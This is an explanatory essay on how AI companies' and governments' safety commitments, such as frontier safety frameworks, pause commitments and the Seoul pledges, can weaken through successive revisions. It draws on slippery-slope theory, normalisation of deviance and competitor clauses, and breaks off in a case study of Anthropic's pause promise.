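# How AI safety commitments weaken step by step: mechanisms, cases and safeguards

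## What AI safety commitments are, and what counts as a slippery slope

An AI safety commitment is a published statement in which a company or lawmaker binds itself or others to a practice meant to limit harm from artificial intelligence. Some commitments are strict ("we will not release such a model"), and some are close to statements of hope ("we may consider further tests"). AI companies began publishing detailed commitments in September 2023, and governments added pledges and laws. Both have since revised many of them, often loosening the terms. A series of revisions is a slippery slope if each concession makes the next one easier. That is a claim about cause and effect, and testing it depends on what the commitments say and who is allowed to rewrite them.

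### Frameworks, bans, pledges and laws

The most detailed commitments are frontier safety frameworks, in which a company sets out how it decides whether a model is too dangerous to train or release. Frontier models are roughly the most capable ones of their day. Anthropic calls its framework the Responsible Scaling Policy, OpenAI has the Preparedness Framework, and Google DeepMind has the Frontier Safety Framework. METR, the research organisation that introduced the concept in 2023, lists twelve companies with such a framework in its survey *Common Elements of Frontier AI Safety Policies* (2025).

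Most frameworks centre on a conditional promise. Holden Karnofsky, who helped develop the idea, describes its form in the Carnegie Endowment's *If-Then Commitments for AI Risk Reduction* (2024). If a model has capability X, then safeguards Y must be in place, and the company delays release or development if it needs time to get them ready. The "if" is a capability threshold, a stated level of dangerous ability that triggers required safeguards. In his example, which concerns weapons of mass destruction, a model crosses the threshold when it can coach a malicious person to the point of having a substantial chance of making and releasing a catastrophically damaging weapon. The company may then offer the model only in settings where a determined person would reliably fail to get that coaching, and it must keep the model's weights (the numbers that make up the trained model) where terrorists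 would be very unlikely to obtain them. A company that cannot do this should neither deploy nor store the model until it can. In practice, that probably means halting development once tests show that the model is nearing the threshold. A promise to halt in this way is called a pause commitment.

Companies can't ask novices to build a weapon with a model's help, so they rely on easier tests, such as questions about biology and chemistry. Some also leave a buffer by acting before a model clearly reaches the threshold. A company can therefore loosen its commitment without changing the threshold, by changing the test or shrinking the buffer.

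Karnofsky sees the conditional form as an appealing compromise, because people who expect the dangerous capability soon can expect real safeguards soon, while people who doubt it will ever arrive are agreeing to little more than some testing. The conditional form also requires little of a company when it signs. Most of the burden comes later, at a moment the company did not choose and perhaps with rivals close behind.

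Some frameworks were always firmer than others. In the versions Karnofsky compared in 2024, OpenAI allowed deployment only of models whose risk, after safeguards, was rated "medium" or lower. Google DeepMind listed thresholds and safeguards but left itself to decide case by case which safeguards to apply at each threshold, and it allowed "additional protocols" instead of a pause in work. By December 2025, METR found that eight of the twelve frameworks had conditions for halting development and all twelve had a passage on updating the document.

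Those passages give each company the power to revise its own policy. Under the Anthropic policy then in force, the chief executive and the Responsible Scaling Officer proposed changes and the board approved them, in consultation with the Long-Term Benefit Trust, a separate body that elects some of the directors. Anthropic also promised to publish the new text, with a change log, before it took effect. At OpenAI, an internal safety advisory group reviews changes and makes a recommendation, which then goes through the company's ordinary decision process. Microsoft's Chief Responsible AI Officer reviews changes, and the company makes them public "where appropriate". Magic, a small developer of coding models, requires board approval and input from external advisers before it raises its threshold. The update clauses that METR quotes from Meta, Naver, Cohere and xAI don't name an approver. None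 of the quoted clauses clearly gives anyone outside the company a veto.

Company bans on particular uses are simpler. A company rules out uses such as weapons work or mass surveillance in its usage policy or a statement of principles. It can usually lift the ban by publishing a new version of the document, though a contract with a customer may prevent it from doing so for a while.

Companies also make voluntary pledges to outside audiences. In May 2024 the British and South Korean governments announced the Frontier AI Safety Commitments at a summit in Seoul. Sixteen companies signed at first, and the UK government's *Frontier AI Safety Commitments, AI Seoul Summit 2024* (2024) records that others had joined by February 2025. Each signatory agreed to publish a safety framework and to set thresholds at which severe risks would be intolerable. Each also committed "not to develop or deploy a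 model or system at all" if it could not keep risks below those thresholds. The full text, archived in AGORA's *Frontier AI Safety Commitments, AI Seoul Summit 2024* (2024), allows the companies' approaches, "as detailed in paragraphs I-VIII", to evolve if the companies explain this publicly and give reasons. The promise not to develop or deploy is in paragraph IV, so the text, read literally, lets a signatory revise even that promise on its own if it publicly explains why.

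Statutes are harder to change, since a legislature has to pass an amendment. A draft bill is much easier to weaken, because its sponsors can change it without repealing anything. The European Union's AI Act also has a code of practice that companies choose to sign. The AI Office, part of the European Commission, oversees the code's drafting and review.

These laws still let companies write their own frameworks. California's SB 53 requires large developers to write, publish and comply with a framework, but the developer decides most of what goes into it. A developer that materially changes its framework must publish the new text and a justification within 30 days. The European code asks signatories for a changelog describing how and why the framework changed, and gives the AI Office access to each update within five business days. It also requires the framework to be at least "state-of-the-art",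 which gives a regulator some basis for objecting to the content. So a company may be able to loosen its framework without breaking the law, even where the law requires it to follow the framework.

### Six ways to loosen one promise

Some edits to a commitment leave its force intact. *Silent Revision* (Zhu, 2026), a study of successive versions of the frameworks, counts a change as material if it alters at least one of six things: scope, threshold or trigger, responsible actor, strength of obligation, disclosure, or consequence. Suppose a company writes: "We will have outside experts test every model before release. We will publish their report. If they find a serious danger, we will not release the model." The company could loosen any one of the six without changing the others.

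| What changes | Looser wording | What the company may now do |
|---|---|---|
| Scope | "…test every flagship model before release" | Release smaller models untested |
| Threshold or trigger | "…test every model within three months of release" | Release first and test afterwards |
| Actor | "We will have our own safety team test every model…" | Do without outsiders |
| Strength of obligation | "We aim to have outside experts test every model…" | Miss the target without breaking its word |
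| Disclosure | "We will publish a summary of their report" | Choose which findings readers see |
| Consequence | "If they find a serious danger, our leadership will review the finding" | Release the model anyway |

Zhu ranks the strength of an obligation by its wording. "Must", "will" and plain statements of present practice are the strongest, followed by "intend" or "aim", then "may" or "consider", and finally "recommend". One framework's promise that a safety case (a written argument that a model is safe enough) "will be updated through red-teaming" became a statement that such cases "may be updated if deemed necessary". But most of the material changes Zhu found were to scope, actor or consequence, which a reader who checks only the verbs will miss. Zhu also treats a list introduced by "including" as defining what the promise covers, so dropping an item is a material change, whereas a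 list introduced by "for example" only illustrates the rule.

### What makes a series of changes a slope

The definition most useful here comes from a law professor, Eugene Volokh, in *The Mechanisms of the Slippery Slope* (2003). For Volokh a slope exists when decision A, which a person might find acceptable, materially increases the probability that others will bring about decision B, which that person opposes. To apply this to safety commitments, call the original rule 0. The move from 0 through A to B is a slippery slope if:

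- B is more likely with A than it would have been without A, all else being equal: P(B if A is adopted) > P(B if A is not adopted);
- B protects people less well than 0 did;
- B would have lost if someone had proposed it at the start, as a direct replacement for 0.

Suppose there is a 10 per cent chance that the invented company will scrap outside testing within three years if it keeps "we will", and a 30 per cent chance if it first moves to "we aim to". Suppose also that scrapping the tests would have been unacceptable at the outset. This is a slippery slope, even though the company will probably never scrap them. Rizzo and Whitman's *The Camel's Nose Is in the Tent* makes the same point about arguments: one tends to lead to another by making it more likely, but not inevitable. The third condition rules out cases where the company would have accepted B at the outset and merely got there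 in two stages.

Under this definition, A can be a sensible revision, adopted on good evidence, and still make a bad one more likely later. A can also make a bad one less likely. Volokh's example is gun registration, which might energise gun-rights groups and so make confiscation less likely. Similarly, a company embarrassed by a first loosening of its commitments could become less likely to loosen them further.

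Volokh's definition is awkward to apply to companies in one respect. He is concerned with what *others* will do after A, and he sets aside the person who fears that he himself will come to accept B. A company revising its own framework is often in that person's position, although its staff, directors and investors may change between revisions. Frederick Schauer, whose 1985 article *Slippery Slopes* Volokh builds on, illustrated this position with people trying to give up smoking, who keep no cigarettes in the house because they expect weaker moments.

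A single large cut to a company's safety commitments can look much like a slippery slope, but it differs because no earlier step made it more likely. Deleting an outside-testing rule in one revision, for example, may do more damage than any gradual decline. The philosopher David Mayo, in *The Role Of Slippery Slope Arguments In Public Policy Debates*, calls a drop with no intermediate steps a "cliff". A revision that loosens fifty commitments on the same day still counts as one step.

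The other pattern is a series of cuts under one steady pressure, which is much harder to distinguish from a slippery slope. Suppose a company loosens its testing rule in three successive years, each time because a competitor is releasing models faster. If the company had held firm in the first year, the same competitor might still have pushed it to the second year's position. In that case, the steps have a common cause, and the earlier ones did not lead to the later ones. Zhu's finding that about three quarters of the traced material changes weakened, removed or relocated a commitment is as consistent with this pattern as with a slippery slope.

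Whether A led to B depends on what would have happened to B if A had never occurred and the pressure had stayed the same, which nobody can observe directly. Simple Justice's *Slip Sliding Away* (2008), a post on Volokh's argument, concedes that it is "often impossible to tell for sure" whether one step raised the likelihood of another. The Volokh Conspiracy's *Slippery Slope June*, Volokh's later serialisation of his article, warns, however, that once B has happened it is easy to assume that powerful social forces made it certain, when an earlier decision may have led to it.

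There is evidence of a slippery slope from a first step, A, to a later step, B, if the people arguing for B cite A as a precedent, if B relies on a clause or a team that A created, or if A removed someone who would have objected. If a rival under the same pressure reached B without ever adopting A, that is evidence against a slope. Competition can also push a developer towards B while A reduces the resistance to it, so how far a slope explains a real case may be a matter of degree.

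### Why people call it a fallacy

Introductory logic books often list the slippery slope among the fallacies, and there are reasonable grounds for suspicion. The argument seems to leave out an obvious option, which is to accept A and refuse B. It also proves too much. Almost any useful institution could be the first step towards something terrible (a police force might become a police state), but nobody concludes that there should be no police. Refusing A carries risks too, since a rule that never bends may provoke a backlash that ends in B. LaFollette's *Living on a Slippery Slope* adds that people who rely on these arguments often have several versions in play, and may switch to another when someone objects to the first.

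Mayo describes the traditional division of slippery slope arguments into two versions. In the logical version, accepting A leaves no principled place to stop before B. In the causal version, accepting A will lead people to accept B, whether or not such a place exists. Showing that one can draw a line between "we aim to test" and "we do not test" answers only the logical version. Volokh argues that the causal version depends on whether other people are likely to draw the line there.

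He grants that slopes would be rare if everyone were fully informed, had unlimited time and held simple, stable preferences, because a B that was unpopular today would be just as unpopular after A. Slopes become possible because people are busy, rely on rules of thumb, and take cues from what others have already decided.

This makes the claim empirical, so it can be true of one sequence and false of another. Schauer thought that many slope claims were exaggerated. In a passage quoted by the health-policy blog The Incidental Economist, he wrote that they "deserve to be viewed skeptically" and that whoever makes one must supply the evidence. The blog's own example is the American federal government's power to tax, which in theory allows a 100 per cent income tax. The power does not lead to such a tax, because nobody has an incentive to impose one.

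Mayo agrees that people overstate the risk, but finds it odd that logicians treat this as a flaw in the form of argument, since sound slippery slope arguments are common. For example, a dieter who turns down a single potato chip is acting on one. Mayo thinks such an argument succeeds when A significantly raises the risk of B and B is bad enough to outweigh A's benefits.

It seems right that anyone who alleges a slippery slope in AI commitments should have to show how the first step made the second more likely, such as by lowering a cost, changing an attitude or shifting who decides. Showing that one step followed the other is not enough. The condensed version of *The Mechanisms of the Slippery Slope* (2003) notes that simply crying "slippery slope" has earned its bad reputation by being too abstract, and calls for historical case studies to separate the legal changes that slopes produced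 from those they did not.

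## How one loosening makes the next more likely

Volokh lists six ways registering guns might lead to confiscating them, and finds only two fairly plausible: a register would tell the police which homes to search, and it might give them legal grounds to do so. The other four are that registration changes people's attitudes to gun ownership, that people ignore it as one small step among many, that it gives gun-control campaigners momentum, and that it deters people from buying guns, which leaves fewer gun-owning voters. The six need different conditions and would show up in different evidence. The same is true of the ways one loosened safety commitment could lead to another.

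### Cost-lowering slopes

Suppose the invented company that promised to have outside experts test every model before release could drop that rule. It would save time and money worth 7, in arbitrary units, but lose 10 in reputation, so it keeps the rule. Then someone suggests exempting the smaller models, which would remove about half of the rule. That would save 4 and lose only 3 in reputation, because the main promise still stands, so the company does it.

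A year later, the company would gain 3 by dropping the remaining half of its tests. If it had dropped that half first, the damage to its reputation might have been 6. But it is no longer known as the company that tests everything, so the damage would now be only 2.

| Step | Worth | Cost in reputation | Net gain |
|---|---|---|---|
| Drop the whole rule at once | 7 | 10 | −3 |
| Drop the first half | 4 | 3 | +1 |
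| Drop the second half afterwards | 3 | 2 | +1 |

The company has now dropped the rule at a total cost of 5, instead of the 10 it would have cost all at once, and nobody has changed their mind about the value of outside testing. Whether the first cut leads to the second depends entirely on how far it lowers the second's cost. If the second half had still cost 4, the company would have stopped halfway. A company that foresees this has a reason to split an unpopular change in two.

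*The Camel's Nose Is in the Tent* has a similar model, with judges in place of the company. Each judge would like to bend a harsh rule for a sympathetic person, but also wants a reputation for following precedent. At first only the most soft-hearted judge will accept the damage to their reputation. That exception gives a slightly less soft-hearted judge something to cite when making a second one, and so on. Each judge gets the satisfaction of being kind, while the weaker rule harms everybody. Most of them would have rejected the end result at the outset. The same could happen across an industry if the first company to abandon outside testing gets the worst headlines and later companies can say that they are following normal practice.

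One step can also lower the financial cost of the next. In another of Volokh's examples, a city considers putting cameras on its street lamps. 20 per cent of voters want no cameras, 20 per cent want cameras without face recognition, and 60 per cent want cameras with it. However, 30 per cent of the people in each of the last two groups think that cameras cost too much. A proposal for cameras with face recognition would therefore get 42 per cent of the vote and fail, while a proposal for plain cameras would get 56 per cent and pass. Once the cameras are up, adding face recognition costs almost nothing, so the objection about money disappears and 60 per cent vote for it. The voters who wanted only plain cameras have helped to bring about face recognition by supporting the first proposal.

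Experience with one step can also make the next easier to justify. A government that has run a modest scheme for some years has already made its early mistakes, so voters may trust it with a bigger scheme. A company that has tested its smaller models in-house for a year will find it easier to argue that it can test its large ones in-house too.

A first step can also raise the benefit of the second. Price controls on retail milk may lead suppliers to produce less, and consumers facing a shortage may then vote to control the price of what dairy farmers buy.

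This mechanism fails if the second step can't use what the first one put in place. Volokh's city, for example, could buy cameras that are incompatible with face recognition. The reputational version also fails if the first cut puts critics on their guard, so that the second does more harm to the company's reputation than it otherwise would have. The clearest evidence of a cost-lowering slope would be a later revision that relies on something an earlier one set up, such as an exemption clause, an in-house testing team or a contract. To test the reputational version, one would compare the reaction to the second cut with the reaction to the same cut at a company that had not made the first. A muted reaction on its own could just mean that people had lost interest in the subject.

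### Unstable middles

Some slippery slopes arise because too few people will defend a compromise. Suppose 100 people must choose among a binding rule (0), a rule that managers may waive at their discretion (A), and no rule (B).

| Number of voters | First choice | Second choice | Last choice |
|---|---|---|---|
| 30 | 0: binding rule | B: no rule | A: discretion |
| 35 | A: discretion | 0: binding rule | B: no rule |
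| 35 | B: no rule | A: discretion | 0: binding rule |

The 30 voters in the first row want the strictest rule but prefer no rule to a weak one. They could reasonably think that a rule managers can waive at will misleads the public, and that people should at least know when they have no real protection.

A proposal to scrap the binding rule outright fails by 65 votes to 35. If someone first proposes making the rule discretionary, that passes by 70 to 30. A proposal to scrap the discretionary rule then passes by 65 to 35, because the 30 strictest voters now side with those who never wanted a rule. The 35 voters who most wanted discretion end up with no rule, their last choice, because they voted for discretion in the first round.

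However, the binding rule would still beat no rule by 65 to 35, so voters would restore it if they could hold another ballot for free. The loosening therefore lasts only if restoring the rule is harder than weakening it was. *The Camel's Nose Is in the Tent* notes that reversing a policy is often expensive. In this example, if the company has dismissed its testers and at least 16 of the 65 decide that rebuilding the rule isn't worth the trouble, the proposal to restore it fails. Volokh gets the same result by assuming that a change needs 55 per cent of the vote, and that people who objected to the cost of the cameras lose their reason for going back once the city has paid for them.

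Voting step by step can produce a result that hardly anyone wanted. *The Camel's Nose Is in the Tent* imagines a country voting on more generous welfare and then on tighter immigration rules to go with it:

- 49 per cent want generous welfare alone, and would rather keep things as they are than have both changes;
- 49 per cent want things to stay as they are, but if welfare becomes generous they want tighter immigration rules as well;
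- 2 per cent want both changes.

Generous welfare passes with 51 per cent of the vote, and tighter immigration rules then pass with a different 51 per cent. Yet 98 per cent of voters would rather have kept the original policies than have both changes.

In Volokh's enforcement-need variant, some people dislike a widely ignored rule more than they dislike either a strict rule or no rule. He imagines a vote on marijuana in which any change needs 55 per cent. A strictly enforced ban would get only 50 per cent if proposed first. But a loosely enforced ban passes with 60 per cent, and strict enforcement then passes with 60 per cent too, because a fifth of the voters would prefer legal marijuana but think contempt for the law is even worse. In this example the law becomes stricter. A safety promise that a company keeps breaking could provoke the same annoyance, which might lead to real enforcement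 or to the promise being deleted on the grounds that nobody was keeping it.

A compromise may also give way because it is tiresome to run, which Volokh calls an administration-cost slope. The US Supreme Court once came within one vote of abandoning the exception that lets governments ban obscene material, partly because the justices found it so hard to decide what was obscene. Volokh also describes an exception to a rule of criminal procedure that covers only "especially serious" crimes. Judges don't like to tell legislators that a crime isn't serious, so they may apply the exception to more and more crimes. Similarly, if a framework requires senior staff to weigh every release on its merits, they could tire of the meetings and settle on a simple rule that most models pass. An exemption for one product line may also seem unfair to the managers of the others, who will ask why theirs don't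 have one.

A compromise is unstable only if a fair number of people like it least of all the options. With a more ordinary spread of opinion, it is safe. For example, if 30 per cent want no cameras, 40 per cent want plain cameras and 30 per cent want face recognition, both outer groups may prefer plain cameras to the opposite extreme. The 40 per cent can then join the face-recognition group to get cameras and the no-camera group to block face recognition. In a real case, the sign of an unstable compromise is a defender of the original strict rule who later argues for scrapping the compromise because it is worse than having no rule. If the only people pushing to scrap it wanted no rule from the beginning, the case needs another explanation.

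### Small-change tolerance

Suppose a company cuts its testing programme five times, each time by 8 per cent of what is left, and its critics object only to cuts of 10 per cent or more. They would object to none of the five cuts, which together remove 34 per cent of the programme (1 − 0.92⁵ ≈ 0.34), though they would have objected to a single cut of that size.

Small cuts make further cuts more likely only if each one resets the point of comparison. The critics mistakenly let this happen by comparing each version with the one before it. Had they compared each version with the original programme, they would have objected at the second cut, which brought the total loss to 15 per cent.

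Volokh gives several reasons why sensible people let small changes pass. They have limited time and would rather spend it on big changes. On minor matters, they defer to experts or to institutions they generally trust. They may also worry that objecting would make them look petty or extreme. Journalists contribute because they struggle to sell editors a story about the sixth step in a sequence. The people who want the changes often care a great deal, and a committed minority can win many small contests against a mildly opposed majority.

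*When misconduct goes unnoticed* (Gino and Bazerman, 2009) tested part of this in the laboratory. Seventy-six people saw photographs of a jar of pennies, each with an estimate of the money inside, and had to approve or reject each estimate. To approve one, they signed a statement that they honestly believed it was accurate to within 10 per cent. They earned 4 per cent of any estimate they approved, but a computer checked one decision in ten and fined them $5 if they had approved an estimate outside that range.

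The jar always held about $10. Half the participants saw estimates that stayed near $10 for ten rounds and then jumped to $14, while the other half saw estimates rise by about 40 cents a round until they reached $14. Over the last six rounds, when both groups saw identical estimates, the group that had seen a gradual rise approved 52 per cent and the other group approved 24 per cent. In a second experiment, 74 participants made their own estimates at the end and earned money for accuracy. Those who had seen the gradual rise guessed $11.14 on average, compared with $10.23 for the others, which suggested that their judgement had shifted a little as well as their tolerance.

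This result has not held up. In February 2025, Bazerman wrote on *When Misconduct Goes Unnoticed*, Many Co-Authors' page about the data behind the paper, that he had taken part in a direct replication of one of the paper's representative studies and that it did not confirm the original result. He has lost faith in the paper's claims and no longer stands by them. He also wrote that Gino was involved in collecting the data for all four studies and that he never had access to the raw data.

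Other experiments have tested people's own cheating, with conflicting results. The Association for Psychological Science's *The Slippery-Slope Effect* describes research in the *Journal of Applied Psychology* in which people whose opportunities to cheat began small and then grew cheated at double the rate of the other groups. Big Think quotes figures that appear to come from the same research. When the reward rose in stages, 60 per cent of people cheated in the final round, for $2.50 a problem. Only about 30 per cent of those with no earlier chance to cheat did so. But the four experiments in *The road to bribery and corruption* (2017) found the reverse. Participants were more likely to commit a severely corrupt act when they had the chance to do it straight away than when they had first committed minor ones. The payoffs were the same in both conditions, so money doesn't explain the difference.

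Of these experiments, the penny-jar one, which failed to replicate, came closest to the situation of a director, journalist or regulator watching a company revise its commitments. The laboratory evidence for small-change tolerance is therefore weak, and anyone who claims that this tolerance explains a real series of revisions needs evidence from the revisions themselves. A run of small edits isn't enough, because careful people also make small edits as they learn. Better evidence would be that objections depended on the size of each edit, regardless of how far the text had already moved from the original, or that critics of a late version were surprised by how much earlier versions had already removed. Small-change tolerance stops working once someone with influence keeps the first version and compares each new one with it.

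### Attitude-altering slopes

People often take a rule's existence as evidence that the rule is right. Someone who knows nothing about peyote, for example, may reasonably infer from its illegality that it is dangerous, since Congress presumably consulted people who know about drugs. Volokh calls this the is-ought heuristic. It creates a slippery slope when adopting A persuades people that A is acceptable, and they then extend that approval to B.

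Suppose a journalist thinks there is a 30 per cent chance that companies' in-house tests are good enough to replace outside ones. She thinks a company would switch to in-house tests 80 per cent of the time if they were good enough and 40 per cent of the time if they weren't. When one company switches, she should raise her estimate to 46 per cent. If a second company switches after its own investigation, she should raise it to 63 per cent, and she now thinks outside testing is probably unnecessary. But if the second company just copied the first, its decision gives her no new evidence, and she should have stayed at 46. If she thinks companies switch to save money whether or not the tests are good enough, even the first switch isn't evidence either way, and she should stay at 30.

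People may also infer a broader rule than anyone decided. In 1979 the US Supreme Court ruled that the police did not need a warrant to record the numbers a person dialled, partly because callers know from their bills that the phone company keeps such records. Some 22 years later, Congress debated similar tracking of internet use. Both sides mostly accepted the telephone decision as correct and argued about whether the internet was like the telephone. They no longer discussed the point about phone bills, which had no obvious counterpart online. Volokh thinks that many people had absorbed a simpler and wider principle than the one the court relied on.

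A first step can also make the next one look moderate. In one experiment, half the participants thought a mid-priced camera was a better deal than a cheap one. When the experimenters added an expensive third camera, participants preferred the mid-priced one to the cheap one by more than two and a half to one. Similarly, after a company has moved from "we will test" to "we aim to test", "we may test" becomes the middle option between the current wording and no commitment at all.

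Volokh conjectures that these slopes are most likely when people have no strong views of their own, when the subject seems to require expertise, and when they trust whoever took the first step. The first two conditions fit AI testing quite well. The third is doubtful when a company saves money by loosening its own promise. If attitudes have shifted, people who opposed A or had no opinion on it should start to defend B on the grounds that A is already accepted practice. A company that cites its own earlier revision is weaker evidence of such a shift, since it may have wanted B all along.

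### Normalisation of deviance

An organisation can also learn the wrong lesson from its own record. In *The Challenger Launch Decision* (1996), the sociologist Diane Vaughan described this pattern in the history of the space shuttle Challenger, which broke apart in January 1986, killing its crew of seven. She called it "normalisation of deviance".

Pairs of rubber rings sealed the joints in the shuttle's booster rockets. The design assumed that hot gas would not damage the rings, but it damaged one on the second shuttle flight, in 1981. Engineers at NASA and at Morton Thiokol, the firm that made the boosters, calculated that the ring could lose more material than it had lost and still seal, and noted that a second ring stood behind it. They classed the risk as acceptable and the flights went on. Later flights brought worse damage, including gas that got past the first ring, and the engineers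 repeated the process. Vaughan describes a recurring sequence: a sign of danger, an official acknowledgement of it, a review of the evidence, an official decision to accept the risk, and another launch. Each acceptance became the starting point for the next review. On the evening before the last launch, Thiokol's engineers advised against flying in the forecast cold, but Thiokol's managers withdrew the advice after NASA managers challenged it.

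In Vaughan's account, the engineers noticed every departure and wrote it down, which distinguishes the case from small-change tolerance. They also mostly followed NASA's procedures, so she does not describe it as rule-breaking. It looks like a slope because the earlier acceptances became part of the technical case for the later ones. However, the pressure to keep to the launch schedule was present throughout and might have led to some of the same decisions even without the earlier ones.

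A short run of releases without serious harm is weak evidence that the risk is small. Suppose that each release without outside testing carries a 5 per cent chance of serious harm. The chance that ten such releases cause none is 0.95¹⁰, or about 60 per cent. If the risk were 1 per cent, the chance would be about 90 per cent. Ten harmless releases are therefore only one and a half times as likely under the smaller risk as under the larger one. If the risk is in fact 5 per cent, a company that takes the first ten as proof that the risk is small and makes ten more has about a 40 per cent chance of causing serious harm at least once in the second ten.

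Volokh describes a related mechanism, the erroneous-evaluation slope, in which people credit a policy with good results that had some other cause. He thinks the danger is greater when the policy's backers also judge it, and when its benefits are easier to see than its drawbacks. Both conditions are likely when a company reviews its own decision to test less, since the reviewers probably supported the decision and the weeks saved are easier to see than a risk that has not yet caused harm.

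Normalisation of deviance should leave a paper trail of waivers that become routine, risk reviews that give the lack of harm so far as a reason to relax a safeguard, and finally a rewritten standard that matches what the organisation was already doing. Deviance is much less likely to become normal where harm follows quickly and visibly, or where the organisation counts a near miss as a failure. A rewritten standard may still be justified if the organisation's new tests showed that the old one was too strict.

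### Political power and momentum

Loosening one commitment may change who decides on the next. Suppose a company's nine-member committee votes 5 to 4 to keep outside tests. A reorganisation then removes two seats reserved for safety staff, both held by people who voted to keep the tests. If the remaining members vote as before, the next vote is 4 to 3 for dropping the tests.

Volokh illustrates the same effect with an example electorate. Half the voters own guns, and 80 per cent of them oppose a ban on handguns. Of the other half, 75 per cent favour it. The ban fails, with 47.5 per cent support. The legislature then requires expensive safety training for new buyers, which many existing owners accept because it doesn't affect them. Over the years fewer people buy guns, and owners fall to 40 per cent of the electorate. Support for the ban rises to 53 per cent, even though owners and non-owners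 each favour it at the same rate as before.

A step can create new supporters as well as remove opponents. If a legislature legalised marijuana but banned advertising for it, a large industry would soon have money to spend on repealing the ban. Likewise, an AI company that opens a new market by loosening a rule will gain customers and a sales team with an interest in loosening it further.

Turnover caused by one loosening doesn't make the next more likely if the newcomers think like the people they replaced, or if they have no say in the decision. To test for this effect, one would compare who held a vote or a veto before and after the first loosening, and ask whether the earlier group would have approved the second. Resignations count only if the first loosening caused them.

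A momentum slope works by changing beliefs about who is strong, even if the real balance of power is unchanged. After the House of Representatives passed the Brady Bill, a gun-control measure, in 1991, supporters announced that the National Rifle Association had lost its hold on Congress. Legislators can't see directly how many votes a lobby can swing, so they guess from its recent results. If it has just lost, they are less afraid to vote against it next time.

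The same reasoning can lead objectors inside a company to stay quiet. Suppose objecting to a revision takes 2 units of effort and goodwill from an employee, and winning would be worth 10 units to her. If she thinks she has a 30 per cent chance of winning, the expected benefit is 3, so she objects. After losing once, she puts her chances at 15 per cent. The expected benefit is now 1.5, which is less than 2, so she keeps quiet even though she dislikes the second revision as much as the first. Her colleagues may then take her silence to mean that nobody minds.

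A defeat can also have the opposite effect, by angering the losing side or showing people who had stayed at home that the outcome is in doubt. New York's repeal of its state prohibition law in 1923 was the first defeat of a movement that had seemed unbeatable, and it encouraged opponents of Prohibition elsewhere. Volokh suggests that a deal in which each side wins something should create no momentum, because it doesn't show which side is stronger. If momentum is the cause, former objectors can be expected to say that they still disagree but see no point in fighting. If they say they have changed their minds, the cause is a change in attitudes, and if they have left the organization, it is a shift in power.

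### Vagueness slopes

Everything so far has involved someone changing a rule. A rule with a vague term can drift while its wording stays the same.

*The Camel's Nose Is in the Tent* explains this with the puzzle of the heap. Taking one grain from a heap of sand always seems to leave a heap, but anyone who applies this principle often enough will end up calling a single grain a heap. The article then adds precedent to the puzzle. It places every case on a scale from 1 (a certain action is clearly right) to 0 (the action is clearly wrong), and calls two cases similar if they are less than 0.1 apart.

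Suppose the action is releasing a model without extra safeguards, under a rule that permits this unless the model gives "substantial" help to someone building a weapon. The company releases a model that scores 0.95. It releases the next, which scores 0.90, because it is similar to the last, and then does the same with one that scores 0.85. After 17 steps of 0.05, it releases a model that scores 0.10, which is close to the clearest case for withholding one. Each comparison was accurate, but the company wrongly assumed that if each model resembles the one before, the last must resemble the first.

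The direction of the drift depends on the early decisions. If the company had started by refusing to release clearly dangerous models, the same reasoning could have led it, step by step, to withhold a harmless one.

According to the article, this kind of drift is more likely when a term is vague, or when it is sharp in theory but hard to measure, which the article calls empirical vagueness. A threshold such as "doubles a novice's chance of success" would be empirically vague, since nobody can run the experiment that would settle it. Drift is also more likely when people disagree about what makes two cases alike. An orange is like a banana because both are fruit, and a banana is like a cigar because both are long and thin, but an orange is not like a cigar. Reviewers could build a similar chain by comparing one model with the last on its test scores, and the next on its size. Terms are sometimes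 left vague deliberately, because people who can't agree on a rule may still agree on a vague phrase.

Drift stops if reviewers compare each case with a fixed example instead of with the last decision, or if they don't treat exceptions as precedents. A sharp line also helps, although people can then argue about where the line should be. If a rule sets the passing score at 70, someone will ask why 69 should fail. Evidence for a vagueness slope would be in the reasons a company gives for its decisions. A drifting company will justify a release by saying that the new model is comparable to an earlier one it judged acceptable, and will say little about the definition in its own rule.

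### Competitor clauses

Some frameworks, including versions of Anthropic's and OpenAI's, have a competitor clause, which lets a company lower its safeguards, or judge its own risk as small, because rivals have released comparable systems with weaker safeguards. Two companies with such clauses could each lower their safeguards in response to the other, but whether they do depends on what else happens.

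Exact matching lets a company lower its safeguards to a weaker competitor's level, but no further, so it doesn't produce a continuing slide. If companies X and Y both start with safeguards of strength 100, neither may lower its own, and both stay at 100 as long as they measure correctly and nothing disturbs either level. If X starts at 100 and Y at 80, X can drop to 80, but then neither can go lower.

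| Case | What happens | Where they end |
|---|---|---|
| Exact matching | Each sees the other at 100 | X 100, Y 100 |
| A shock | Y cuts to 80 in an emergency, X matches it, and the emergency ends | X 80, Y 80 |
| Repeated errors | Each in turn judges the other to be 5 weaker than it is | 95, then 90, then 85, and falling |

In the second case, Y might have gone back to 100 when its emergency ended. But by then X was at 80, and Y's own clause lets Y stay at 80 too. Either company may raise its safeguards again, but the clause requires neither to do so, and each can cite the other as its reason for waiting.

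The third case is the one where the loosening continues. Companies can't fully see each other's safeguards, so some misjudgement is likely. If a company overestimates its rival's safeguards, the clause gives it no reason to raise its own, but if it underestimates them, it may cut its own. Safeguards can therefore weaken even when companies' estimates are right on average.

A clause that limits added risk can let total risk keep rising, even if every company applies it correctly. Suppose that each company may release a model if doing so adds no more than 5 per cent to the risk from models already on the market. Each release then raises the baseline against which the next company measures its own model. After ten releases that each add the full 5 per cent, the total risk is 63 per cent higher than at the start.

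If a competitor clause is causing one company's loosening to lead to another's, we would expect the first company to weaken its safeguards before the second, and the second to cite that change when it invokes the clause. It also matters whether the first company's safeguards were in fact weaker at the time, and whether the second company tightened its own after the first did. If a third company in the same race to release had no such clause but loosened its rules just as much, the clause probably made little difference.

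## Anthropic's promise to pause, 2023 to 2026

Anthropic published its Responsible Scaling Policy on 19 September 2023. Its central promise was to stop training or releasing more powerful models if the right safeguards weren't ready. Anthropic removed that promise on 24 February 2026, having revised the policy three times before then, and has revised the policy at least four times since. All versions are public, so readers can check whether the smaller revisions helped bring about the removal.

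### The promise before 2026

The first version sorted safeguards into AI Safety Levels, or ASLs. ASL-2 was the basic set, and ASL-3 was a stricter set for more dangerous models, such as those that could help someone make a biological weapon. Anthropic described these two levels in detail but left ASL-4 and above largely undefined. *Anthropic's RSP v3.0*, from the research organisation GovAI, explains that the company committed to pause if it couldn't put adequate safeguards in place before reaching the next level. PC Gamer's *Anthropic ditches its defining safety promise to pause dangerous AI development* quotes the original wording, which said the system "implicitly requires us to temporarily pause training of more powerful models" when safety work falls behind.

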